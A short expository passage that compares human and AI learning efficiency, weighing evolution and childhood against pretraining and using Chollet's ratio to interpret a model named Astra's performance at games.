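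Evolution further complicates the comparison, because children are born with brains shaped over millions of generations, while a model starts with random weights. Some researchers therefore compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together. The size of the human genome limits this argument. Its three billion letters hold only about 750 megabytes, far less than the weights of a large model, and most of that does not describe the brain. Evolution must therefore have supplied mainly a good way to learn, with little stored knowledge. Children can also choose what to look at, test their guesses and get answers from adults, which makes an hour of their experience more useful than an hour of someone else's recordings.

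This disagreement affects how to interpret Astra's success at the games. If prior knowledge includes pretraining for Astra, and evolution and upbringing for people, the denominator of Chollet's ratio is far larger for Astra, and people remain the more efficient learners. If only experience during the games counts, Astra needed less of it than people did.
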